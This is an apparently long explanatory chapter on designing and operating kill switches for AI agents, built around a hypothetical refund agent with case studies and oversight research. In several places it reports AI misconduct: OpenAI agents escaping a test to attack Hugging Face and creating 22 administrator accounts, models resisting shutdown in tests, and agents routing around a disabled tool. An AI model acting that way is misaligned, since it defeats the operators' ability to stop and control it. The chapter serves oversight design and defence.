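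A colleague could still switch the agent back on by mistake. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2026) requires the device that isolates a machine from its energy supply to be lockable if an operator can't check from every access point that the power is still off. The software equivalent is a stop that only a few named people can lift.

### Grades of stop

A badly worded reply doesn't justify shutting down the whole refund service, while a stream of false payments might. The retailer can build several grades of stop and choose between them:

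| Grade | What it halts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Refunds above a set number per hour | The fault, at a lower rate |
| Disable one function | Payments, for example | Reading emails, looking up orders and writing replies |
| Withdraw credentials and tools | Access to the mailbox, orders and payments | The agent's program and the model, which can still produce text |
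| Roll back | The current version of the agent | An earlier version, with its own faults |
| Stop the model | New output | The program and any instructions it has already received |
| Cut the network or power | Everything on that server or connection | Copies elsewhere, and payments already with the bank |

Slowing the agent is useful when a clerk suspects a problem but isn't sure. If the agent normally pays 240 refunds an hour, a limit of 60 cuts the rate of loss by three-quarters while someone investigates. Honest customers wait longer, but most would probably accept a delay of an hour or two.

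Disabling a single function is suitable when the fault clearly lies there. With its payment tool disabled, the agent that pays on non-existent orders could still tell customers where their parcels are. However, Perez warns that an agent's program may respond to a missing tool by retrying, using another tool or finding a different route. A refund agent that can't send money might issue store credit instead, so the retailer should disable every tool that can give customers something of monetary value, not just the payment tool.

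Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to other systems. Revoking them works even if the program keeps running, because the other systems refuse its requests. Revoking access is more complicated if the agent has passed work to sub-agents, such as one that checks photographs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Without such a link, someone would have to find and stop each sub-agent separately.

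A *rollback* replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one. This helps if the latest update introduced the fault, but not if a postal strike has changed the claims coming in. It may not help against an attack either, since the earlier version could be just as vulnerable. The retailer also has to keep the old version in working order, including its instructions and tool settings. If it rents the model, the supplier may already have withdrawn the older version.

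Because the retailer rents the model, it can stop sending requests, but only the supplier can switch the model off, and doing so would affect the supplier's other customers. Even after the requests stop, the agent's program may still have a payment instruction waiting to run.

Cutting the network or power is technically the simplest way to stop a system. In a single building, "you literally unplug a cable", says Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* But cutting the power can destroy the logs that investigators need, and someone may start the program again on another server. This method makes sense when the others have failed or when nobody trusts the software on the server any more.

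These stops cannot recall an email or a payment already sent. The retailer needs a separate procedure to find the affected customers, correct their records and ask for money back.

### Keeping the service going

A kill switch should put a system into a safe state, which depends on what the system does. A driverless car should be parked out of traffic. A trading system might cancel its open orders and send no new ones, although the shares it already holds can still lose value. If a loan-scoring model is shut off, staff can handle the applications. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

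A safe state also has to last. In 2013, a parked oil train rolled away and destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, after firefighters shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes. The refund agent could start running again after a shutdown because many cloud services automatically restart a program that has ended. The switch has to block that restart as well as end the program.

*AI Mode Switcher*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a design that lets people switch off a product's AI component when they need to. On Baidu's autonomous minibus, for example, a staff member can return to manual driving by braking. The retailer could apply the pattern by keeping its website, order tracking and returns labels separate from the agent. Customers could then still file claims while the agent was off, and those claims would go to the fallback.

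CSIRO notes that without the AI, a product performs only as well as its other components, so much of the pattern's value depends on them. If a clerk needs three minutes per claim, handling 417 claims an hour would take 21 clerks. If ordinary code could approve 60% of claims, such as those on unopened items bought within the last 30 days, about 167 an hour would remain, which nine clerks could handle. With only five clerks, the queue would grow by 67 claims an hour, and the retailer would have to decide which customers wait.

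Clerks who never handle claims will also get slower at it. Sending them 2% of each day's claims, about 200, would keep them in practice and let the retailer compare their decisions with the agent's.

CSIRO also warns that repeatedly switching the AI on and off can harm performance in systems that work in real time. Delays matter less for a retailer answering emails than for a car, but switching can still confuse customers if the agent and a clerk answer alternate emails. The retailer could keep the agent off for at least an hour after each stop and have each clerk keep the claims they have opened.

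### Rules for the switch itself

TechTarget advises keeping the kill switch outside the agent's own software, arguing that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so. Gemini usually obeyed in Munirathinam's tests, so that claim is too strong, but a designer gains nothing by relying on obedience. Even if the agent obeys, one crash can disable both the agent and the switch if they share a server, and an agent with broad permissions could accidentally damage the switch. The retailer should give the switch its own server and credentials, and should not give the agent permission to change either.

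The monitoring should be separate too, since an attacker who controls the agent's server could falsify what the operator sees. NVIDIA's Sentry design monitors agents from outside the machine they run on, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary.

A network fault could prevent a stop command from arriving. In many designs, the switch therefore regularly sends a message that permits the agent to keep running, and the agent stops if the messages are interrupted. The European Union's regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested data-centre chips that would stop working unless a message arrived every minute.

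Choosing how long to wait involves a compromise. Suppose the switch sends a signal to the payment gate every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and the network loses 1% of signals at random. If the gate blocked payments after one missing signal, it would make about 86 *false stops* a day, meaning stops when nothing was wrong. If it waited for three missing signals in a row, it would make about one every four months:

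8,640 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0086 false stops a day

This adds a delay of about 30 seconds, during which the agent handles three or four claims. Real networks often lose signals in bursts, so the retailer should measure its own losses before choosing a number. The signal must also come from the switch, not the agent, because an agent can run normally while paying the wrong people.

A switch is more useful if it can stop part of a system. Factory engineers call the area that one button controls its *span of control*. According to *Safety of machinery*, iTeh's summary of the ISO standard, this can be a section, a whole machine or a group of machines. The retailer might want to stop refunds for one customer, one region or one product. To do that, it has to attach those details to every payment beforehand, so that the gate can block the right ones. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar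 foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

A narrow stop can miss part of the problem. For example, blocking one account does little against a fraudster with 50. The clerk's main button should therefore stop all payments, with no options to choose from. A supervisor can narrow the stop once someone understands the fault.

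The switch should also preserve evidence. Engineers need the agent's version, its instructions, the emails it read and the actions it requested, along with a record of who ordered the stop, when and why. It is safest to copy these continuously to storage that the agent can't alter, because a log kept only on the agent's server may not survive a power cut. The retailer can also use these records to identify which customers to contact.

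Finally, staff need to rehearse. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdown drills, even on systems in use, to measure the response time and check that credentials stop working. The retailer could begin with the copy of the system from its red-team exercise, then shut down the live system in one small region on a quiet morning. The drill should test the people as well as the software, because the night clerk might not be able to find the button, or the staff who are supposed to take over might have expired passwords.

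A few successful drills are weak evidence that a kill switch is reliable. By the same calculation as for clean test results, ten successes in a row are compatible with a switch that fails about 26% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The retailer can't hold hundreds of full drills, but software can test the technical part every night by revoking a dummy account's access and attempting a payment. After 300 nights without a failure, the upper bound on that part's failure rate would be about 1%, though the bound for the people who operate the switch would still depend on the drills.

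### Restarting

Work queues up while an agent is off, which increases the pressure to turn it back on. In industrial machinery, resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine. The same rule is valuable for agents because it makes clearing the stop and resuming work separate steps. It prevents mistakes like Microsoft's accidental relaunch of its Tay chatbot during testing.

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. Any clerk might be able to stop the refund agent, but the retailer could require both the refunds manager and someone outside the product team to approve its return. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes enforcing this by keeping an agent halted until an identified person cryptographically signs the decision to restart it. Some decisions need signatures from a set number of people in a larger group. Nobody can then approve a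 restart anonymously or plausibly deny it later. The signers still need evidence to base their decision on, because a signature doesn't show that the decision was sensible.

Aviation is a useful model for what evidence to ask for. Perez describes how US regulators grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause of its two crashes, and set no date for its return. They lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying corrections that every aircraft needed before flying again. The Boeing 787 returned from its 2013 grounding once operators had modified its battery system by an approved method. In both cases, regulators required proof that the danger had gone, but the aircraft could return before the accident investigation was complete.

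This distinction helps when engineers can't explain a model's behaviour. They may never find out why the refund agent paid on non-existent orders, but they can make the payment system check that an order exists. They should then retest the agent as they would after a red-team finding. If an attack might have caused the behaviour, they should also revoke the agent's old credentials and restart it from a clean state, because its stored conversations could still contain hostile instructions. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones.

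Even good test results leave some doubt, so it makes sense to return in stages. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, restoring access gradually after training a filter to block the known method of bypassing its safeguards, and finishing on 1 July. The refund agent might return as follows:

1. The agent proposes decisions but can't pay, while clerks decide the same claims independently.
2. It handles 5% of claims, with a low limit on each refund, and clerks check every result.
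3. It handles all the claims from one region, and clerks check a random sample.
4. It returns to full service, with the circuit breakers set more tightly than before for the first few weeks.

Each stage should last long enough to reveal the failures that matter. At the 5% stage, the agent handles 500 claims a day, so it would need six days without a failure to match its original test, in which it handled 3,000 claims without one. The retailer should also decide beforehand what would send the agent back a stage, since managers who have just announced its return will be reluctant to reverse that decision.

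A six-hour stop with no fallback would leave about 2,500 emails waiting, possibly including the ones that caused the trouble. Staff should set aside any that resemble those and release the rest gradually, so that a burst of legitimate refunds doesn't trip the circuit breaker. The agent should judge each claim by the date the email arrived. Otherwise a customer who wrote on day 30 could lose a refund because the retailer's system was off until day 31.

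## How long a human-operated stop takes

A kill switch may cut off the refund agent's payments within a second of a clerk pressing the button, but the fault could have started hours earlier. The *stopping time* runs from the start of a fault to the end of its effects. It consists of detection (until someone notices the fault), decision (until someone chooses to stop the system) and execution (until the stop has taken effect). Together they determine the loss:

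loss = harm per hour × (detection + decision + execution) + harm already under way

Suppose a faulty update makes the agent grant wrong refunds of $100 in 20% of cases. At 10,000 cases a day, that is about 83 wrong refunds an hour, or $8,333. Each is below the $200 limit, so no clerk has to approve it. If staff take three hours to notice, one to decide and half an hour to act, the retailer loses $37,500. Before the stop, the agent may also have emailed 50 customers promising refunds it hadn't yet paid. If the retailer honours those promises, it loses another $5,000.

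The retailer can use the formula to decide what to improve first. Replacing the half-hour shutdown with an instant one would save about $4,167. Noticing the fault after one hour instead of three would save $16,667.

The harm per hour isn't always constant. If customers tell each other about the fault, the rate of loss might start at $1,000 an hour and double every hour. The retailer would then lose about $31,000 in four and a half hours but only $15,000 in three and a half, so saving any one hour would roughly halve the loss.

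### Knight Capital, 2012

In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS followed fixed rules and had no learned model, but Knight's staff faced the same problem as the operators of any fast automated system. This account of what happened on 1 August 2012 follows the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

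The trouble began with an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 its engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

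At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position came from.

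SMARS kept trading for about 45 minutes while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had a *short* position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. Stopping the orders didn't prevent all of this loss, because Knight still had the positions. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to an SEC press release (2013).

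Staff noticed the problem soon after the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis and failed repairs. They could have disconnected the router first, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router, SMARS, accounted for at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, which may have made staff reluctant to turn it off. Yet elsewhere in the firm, one trading group already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, triggered when losses passed a limit.

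### The GPT-4o update, 2025

OpenAI faced a slower failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company released the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

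Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy. But this written standard couldn't trigger a stop, because nobody was measuring whether the model met it.

The release and the response went as follows:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
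| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it and began monitoring its use |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the fault; late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

Detection therefore took about three days and the rollback another day. OpenAI says it rolled back gradually to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Changing the instructions first was sensible because it reduced the harm per hour while OpenAI prepared the slower rollback.

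The refund agent's errors can be measured in money, but the harm from an hour of bad advice to millions of people is hard to estimate. This makes it difficult to decide when a stop is worthwhile, and easy to wait for more data. OpenAI has since said that testers' judgement that a model behaves poorly can block a release, even when the measurements look good. The retailer could apply a similar rule after release. If two experienced clerks thought the agent's replies had become strange, a supervisor would read a sample that day.

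### Who notices first

Users and engineers often notice a fault before any monitoring software does. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The generative-AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control.

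This is partly because nearly half of these AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitors may have improved since. But Chen and colleagues point out that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. One of these raises an alert if more than 4% of a service's calls to other software fail within 60 minutes. It wouldn't detect a refund agent that pays the wrong people, because every payment goes through.

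An organisation may not realise that its own system is the source of the harm. Perez describes how OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

If the retailer had a clerk watch every decision as the agent made it, the clerk would have less than nine seconds for each of the 417 cases an hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem *oversight saturation*, in which agents produce work faster than people can examine it and the checking becomes a reflex.

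Even with enough time, people tend to miss things that seldom appear. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed results from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on half the screens for some participants and on a tenth for the others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

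Other researchers think people miss more targets when targets are rare because they then want more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, describe earlier experiments in which people missed 10% of common targets but 30% to 40% of rare ones. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. If the refund agent has four faults a year, a clerk who checks it hourly will find one in about every 2,000 checks, far rarer than the targets in these experiments.

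The two explanations suggest different remedies. If attention drifts, the retailer should keep each watch short. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks, dividing long watches among several people and tracking whether they accept more of an agent's work as they tire. If operators have come to expect that nothing is wrong, practice may help. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, made people more willing to report targets in the long stretch that followed. A clerk could spend the first ten minutes of each shift looking for planted faults.

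Neither remedy is certain to work well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the problem as particularly stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets did no better than having two people check each image. For the refund agent, adding a second clerk may help more than designing a better training exercise.

### Trusting the machine too readily

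*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in areas such as aviation found that the bias leads people to overlook problems the machine hasn't flagged and to follow its wrong advice.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an AI coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants used the agent on six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at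 four or five out of five.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure is at best a rough estimate because it comes from only six people. Seeing how their earlier solutions turned out may have helped more. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round, before they saw those results, and 51% in the second, although practice could explain some of the gain.

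Observers can't easily tell whether an operator is checking properly. Participants who fixed a defect took nearly twice as long over the task and spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. An operator who is constantly clicking may therefore be paying less attention than one who looks idle. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a small study of agents that use websites, found that even attentive participants missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and that many lost track of whether the agent was still running.

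Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among experienced staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the other nine used paid online volunteers, who had no stake in the answer and a reason to hurry. A clerk who has handled refunds for ten years, and who will have to deal with customers angered by a mistake, could well do better.

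Governments have often relied on human oversight without such evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk-assessment tool. Green found them by searching recent legislation, academic work, news reports and the tools' own documentation, and sorted them by the role they gave to people. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that a person be free to overrule the machine, and some called for "meaningful" oversight.

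Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight expected of them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled algorithms, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the algorithm recommended for release. Training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output didn't eliminate automation bias. Green argues that oversight requirements create a false sense of security and shift the blame for a bad system onto the people at the bottom of the organisation. He wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

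His evidence mostly concerns people who judge one decision at a time, which is harder in some ways than noticing that a whole system has gone wrong. A clerk who can't tell whether a particular claim is honest may still see that refunds have doubled since the morning. Experience may also change how people supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. It's not clear from this whether they interrupt at the right moments. Still, the retailer may get more from its clerks by having them investigate unusual totals than by asking them to approve hundreds of refunds.

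### Hesitating when a stop is costly

Operators who have noticed a fault may still not stop the system. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch" because a shutdown disrupts operations and harms competitiveness. The person who orders a stop is responsible for a visible interruption and may never be able to show what harm it prevented.

Aviation has unusually good figures on this. If an aircraft is unstable below a set height, for instance too fast, airline rules require the pilots to perform a *go-around*, in which they abandon the landing, climb and try again. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report from earlier data that up to 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of these end in the required go-around. At the upper figure, 100,000 approaches would include 4,000 unstable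 ones, of which about 120 would end in a go-around.

To find out why, the project's researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers. Pilots described their most recent unstable approach, including what they had noticed and what pressure they had felt. To compare landings with go-arounds, the researchers randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both to recall one or the other. Many pilots considered the rules unrealistic. Crews communicated poorly about the decision, and managers showed little interest in whether crews complied.

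Pilots also have a good reason to hesitate, since they report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis accept that the existing rules may require go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. But they also cite a study that found go-arounds could have prevented 83% of *runway excursions* (aircraft running off the runway) over 16 years. Pilots who routinely ignore a rule because most landings turn out well are likely to ignore it on a dangerous approach too.

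The project's recommendations would also suit the retailer's refund operation. The project suggests that automatic alerts could be the most effective single improvement, because they leave less to the pilot's judgement. It also recommends that managers set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The retailer could likewise review every alarm after which a clerk let the agent continue, even if no harm followed.

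People can fail to stop a machine even when doing so is easy. Perez describes an accident at a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The riders needed no permission to press the button, so giving everyone the power to stop a system doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

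### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Software can compare a measurement with a threshold every hour and stop the agent at once, without the boredom or worry about a manager's reaction that can delay a human operator. This removes almost all the time needed to decide on and carry out a stop, but choosing the threshold is difficult.

A fixed dollar limit is a crude trigger for a circuit breaker. Suppose honest refunds come to $12,000 an hour during the day. The fault would raise the total to about $20,300, just enough to trip the $20,000 circuit breaker. At night, with half as many claims, the total would be only about $10,200, so the breaker wouldn't trip and the agent could keep running until morning.

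Comparing the agent with its own normal behaviour works better. If it usually pays 240 of 417 claims an hour, chance typically moves that number by about ten either way. An alarm set at 264 refunds would go off by chance in about 1% of hours. The fault would produce about 323 refunds, so the alarm would catch it easily. At quieter times, the retailer should adjust the threshold to the number of claims.

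One per cent sounds low, but a year has 8,760 hours, so the retailer would get about 88 false alarms. If the agent has four real faults a year and the monitor catches 90% of them, it will catch 3.6 on average:

share of alarms that are real = 3.6 / (3.6 + 87.6) ≈ 4%

A clerk could dismiss every alarm and be right 96% of the time, which makes it very tempting to stop checking them. An attacker could make this worse by setting off alarms deliberately. The Singapore Consensus mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear down human reviewers with approval requests.

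Real monitoring systems can do much better than 4%. Chen and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 11.0% for Microsoft's generative-AI incidents and 3.8% for other services. But Microsoft had very many real incidents, and its figures include incidents that people reported, so a retailer with four faults a year shouldn't expect false-alarm rates that low.

The retailer can reduce the false alarms in several ways, each with a cost:

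- **Raise the threshold.** At 280 refunds an hour, chance alone would cause a false alarm less than once a year. The monitor would still catch the 20% fault but would usually miss one that granted wrong refunds in 6% of cases, which costs $2,500 an hour.
- **Wait for two high readings in a row.** If the hours were independent, this would cut the false alarms at the lower threshold from 88 a year to about one. It would also add an hour to detection, at a cost of $8,333 for the 20% fault.
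- **Measure over a longer period.** A fault in 2% of cases adds only eight refunds an hour, too few to stand out. Over a day it adds 200, about four times the usual random variation, but by then it has cost $20,000.

Checking more often would also produce more false alarms. With the same 1% false-alarm rate, a check every minute would produce more than 5,000 a year. All these figures are optimistic, because real claims vary by more than chance. They rise after holidays and sales, often for several hours at a time, so two high readings in a row are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. The retailer should test any threshold on its past records before using it.

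Another weakness of automatic triggers is that they respond only to what somebody decided to measure. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that none of the company's release tests covered. The retailer's clerks should therefore keep their stop button even if the automatic monitor works well.

### Letting the machine pause and a person decide on restarting

The retailer can have software pause payments automatically and a clerk decide when to resume them. An hourly check would usually catch the 20% fault within about an hour, cutting the loss from $37,500 to around $8,000.

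This arrangement also makes hesitation less harmful, because once payments have paused, a delay only keeps customers waiting. If the agent kept running until someone acted, the retailer would lose money every minute and might never recover it. The clerk can look for the cause without the pressure that Knight's engineers faced while their router was still trading.

The restart needs a test, because after so many false alarms the clerk will otherwise soon approve it without checking. The clerk could examine ten randomly chosen refunds from the past hour. During the 20% fault, about a quarter of the refunds paid would be wrong, so a sample of ten would include at least one wrong refund about 95% of the time. At three minutes per refund, the check takes half an hour. If all ten are correct, the clerk resumes payments and keeps watching. If any is wrong, payments stay off until an engineer has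 investigated.

With 88 false alarms a year, these checks would keep payments off for a total of about 44 hours, and around 200 claims would build up during each check. The retailer could avoid most of these interruptions by using both thresholds. At 264 refunds an hour, the software would alert a clerk to examine the sample while payments continued. At 280, it would pause payments before the clerk examined the sample. The best settings depend on the relative costs of a false stop and a missed fault, which the retailer can estimate over a year in its risk-management plan.

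The clerk's decisions need monitoring as well. If the time between a pause and a restart falls from half an hour to two minutes over several months, the clerk has probably stopped reading the claims. A supervisor could occasionally put a refund known to be wrong in the sample to see whether the clerk finds it, and tell the clerk the result straight away.

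## When a stop is missing, incomplete or harmful

When an AI system causes harm that becomes public, it usually keeps running, according to Perez's study of 1,213 incidents. Even when someone stops a system, the stop can leave part of it running or hurt people.

### What stopped the system in 1,213 incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Perez took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, used 80 of them to develop a set of coding rules, and had two language models apply the rules to the other 1,400. The models were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and neither saw the other's answers. They answered three questions about each incident:

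1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
2. What stopped the system, if anything did?
3. Was a stop feasible, and if none existed, was the missing piece technology or legal authority?

The first question removed 187 incidents. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
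| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Kill switches in the narrow sense therefore made up 13% of the stops. In some of the other incidents, the harm was over before any operator could have pressed a button. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died.

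Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. For 126 of those 632, a stop would have required new technology. In the remaining 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to make someone else use it. One example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used its scores for years despite documented inaccuracy and racial skew. Ignoring the scores would have required no new technology, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending the program.

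For agentic systems, which in this study include self-driving cars and patrolling robots, legal authority was missing in only five of 35 cases (14%). It was missing in 20% of the cases involving physical harm, but in 83% to 92% of those involving informational, societal or economic harm. The refund agent fits both patterns, because it acts by itself but the harm it does is economic. Since the retailer owns the agent and can authorise its own staff to stop it, the likelier problems are a switch that doesn't work or one that nobody uses.

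Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems that only return an output. It is unclear whether this is because institutions are warier of agentic systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

### How reliable the figures are

The two models often disagreed. Researchers usually report such agreement both as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

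kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was the AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Was a stop feasible? | 60% | 0.32 |

The kappas are low partly because most incidents had the same answer. For the second question, a kappa of 0.46 implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, since both usually answered that nothing had stopped the system.

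The third question is the bigger concern. The models agreed on 60% of incidents and gave different answers for about 485. Perez previewed the disagreements in 200 incidents, then wrote rules and used them to settle the rest, but personally decided the cases that involved agents or physical harm. The division into 340 unused stops and 632 absent ones depends heavily on those decisions. The 80% figure is firmer, because settling the contested cases the other way would only raise it to about 86%.

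Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. These were deliberately hard cases, so the 21% error rate doesn't apply to the whole set, but the errors show that two models can make the same mistake. Even if a fifth of the 972 answers were wrong, nothing would have stopped the system in about 64% of incidents.

The definition of a stop is debatable too. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez doesn't count the withdrawal as a stop because the harm was already over. But the count of stops includes Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. It's hard to see why the two cases should be counted differently.

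The weakest finding is that the gap is mostly legal. The coding rules classified harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, on the ground that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders, although they also listed reliable screening of such content as technically infeasible. Reclassifying 191 of the 506 cases as technical would make most of the gaps technical, and informational harms alone account for 236. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice, and has no figure for how often the two models agreed on it.

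Finally, the database contains only publicly reported incidents. If a circuit breaker pauses the refund agent after an hour, the retailer loses about $8,000 and no newspaper reports it. The database includes near harms, but a stop that works without attracting attention is less likely to be recorded. The study therefore probably understates how often stops work, especially automatic ones. The retailer can't use it to estimate what share of faults companies catch in time. It is better evidence about failures that become public, where stops are uncommon and usually come from an institution.

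### Stopping one part and missing another

Suppose the retailer's exchanges team makes its own copy of the refund agent, with a separate login to the payment system. A few months later, the original starts paying refunds for orders that don't exist. A clerk stops it, but the copy has the same fault and keeps paying.

OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible. On 29 July they shut down one more saved version from the same family, which they had found in light use. This happened inside a single company, with executives receiving regular reports and outside specialists helping. The responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Revoking an agent's original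 password does not disable accounts like these.

The retailer can reduce this risk by putting the stop at a point that every copy's refunds have to pass through. If all refunds go through one payment gate, closing it blocks refunds from the original agent, the exchanges team's copy and any copy that nobody remembers. Some models have acted against shutdown in tests, so the gate should work whether or not the agent cooperates. The retailer also needs a list of its agents and their logins. After a stop, staff should search the payment records for refunds from any login that isn't on the list.

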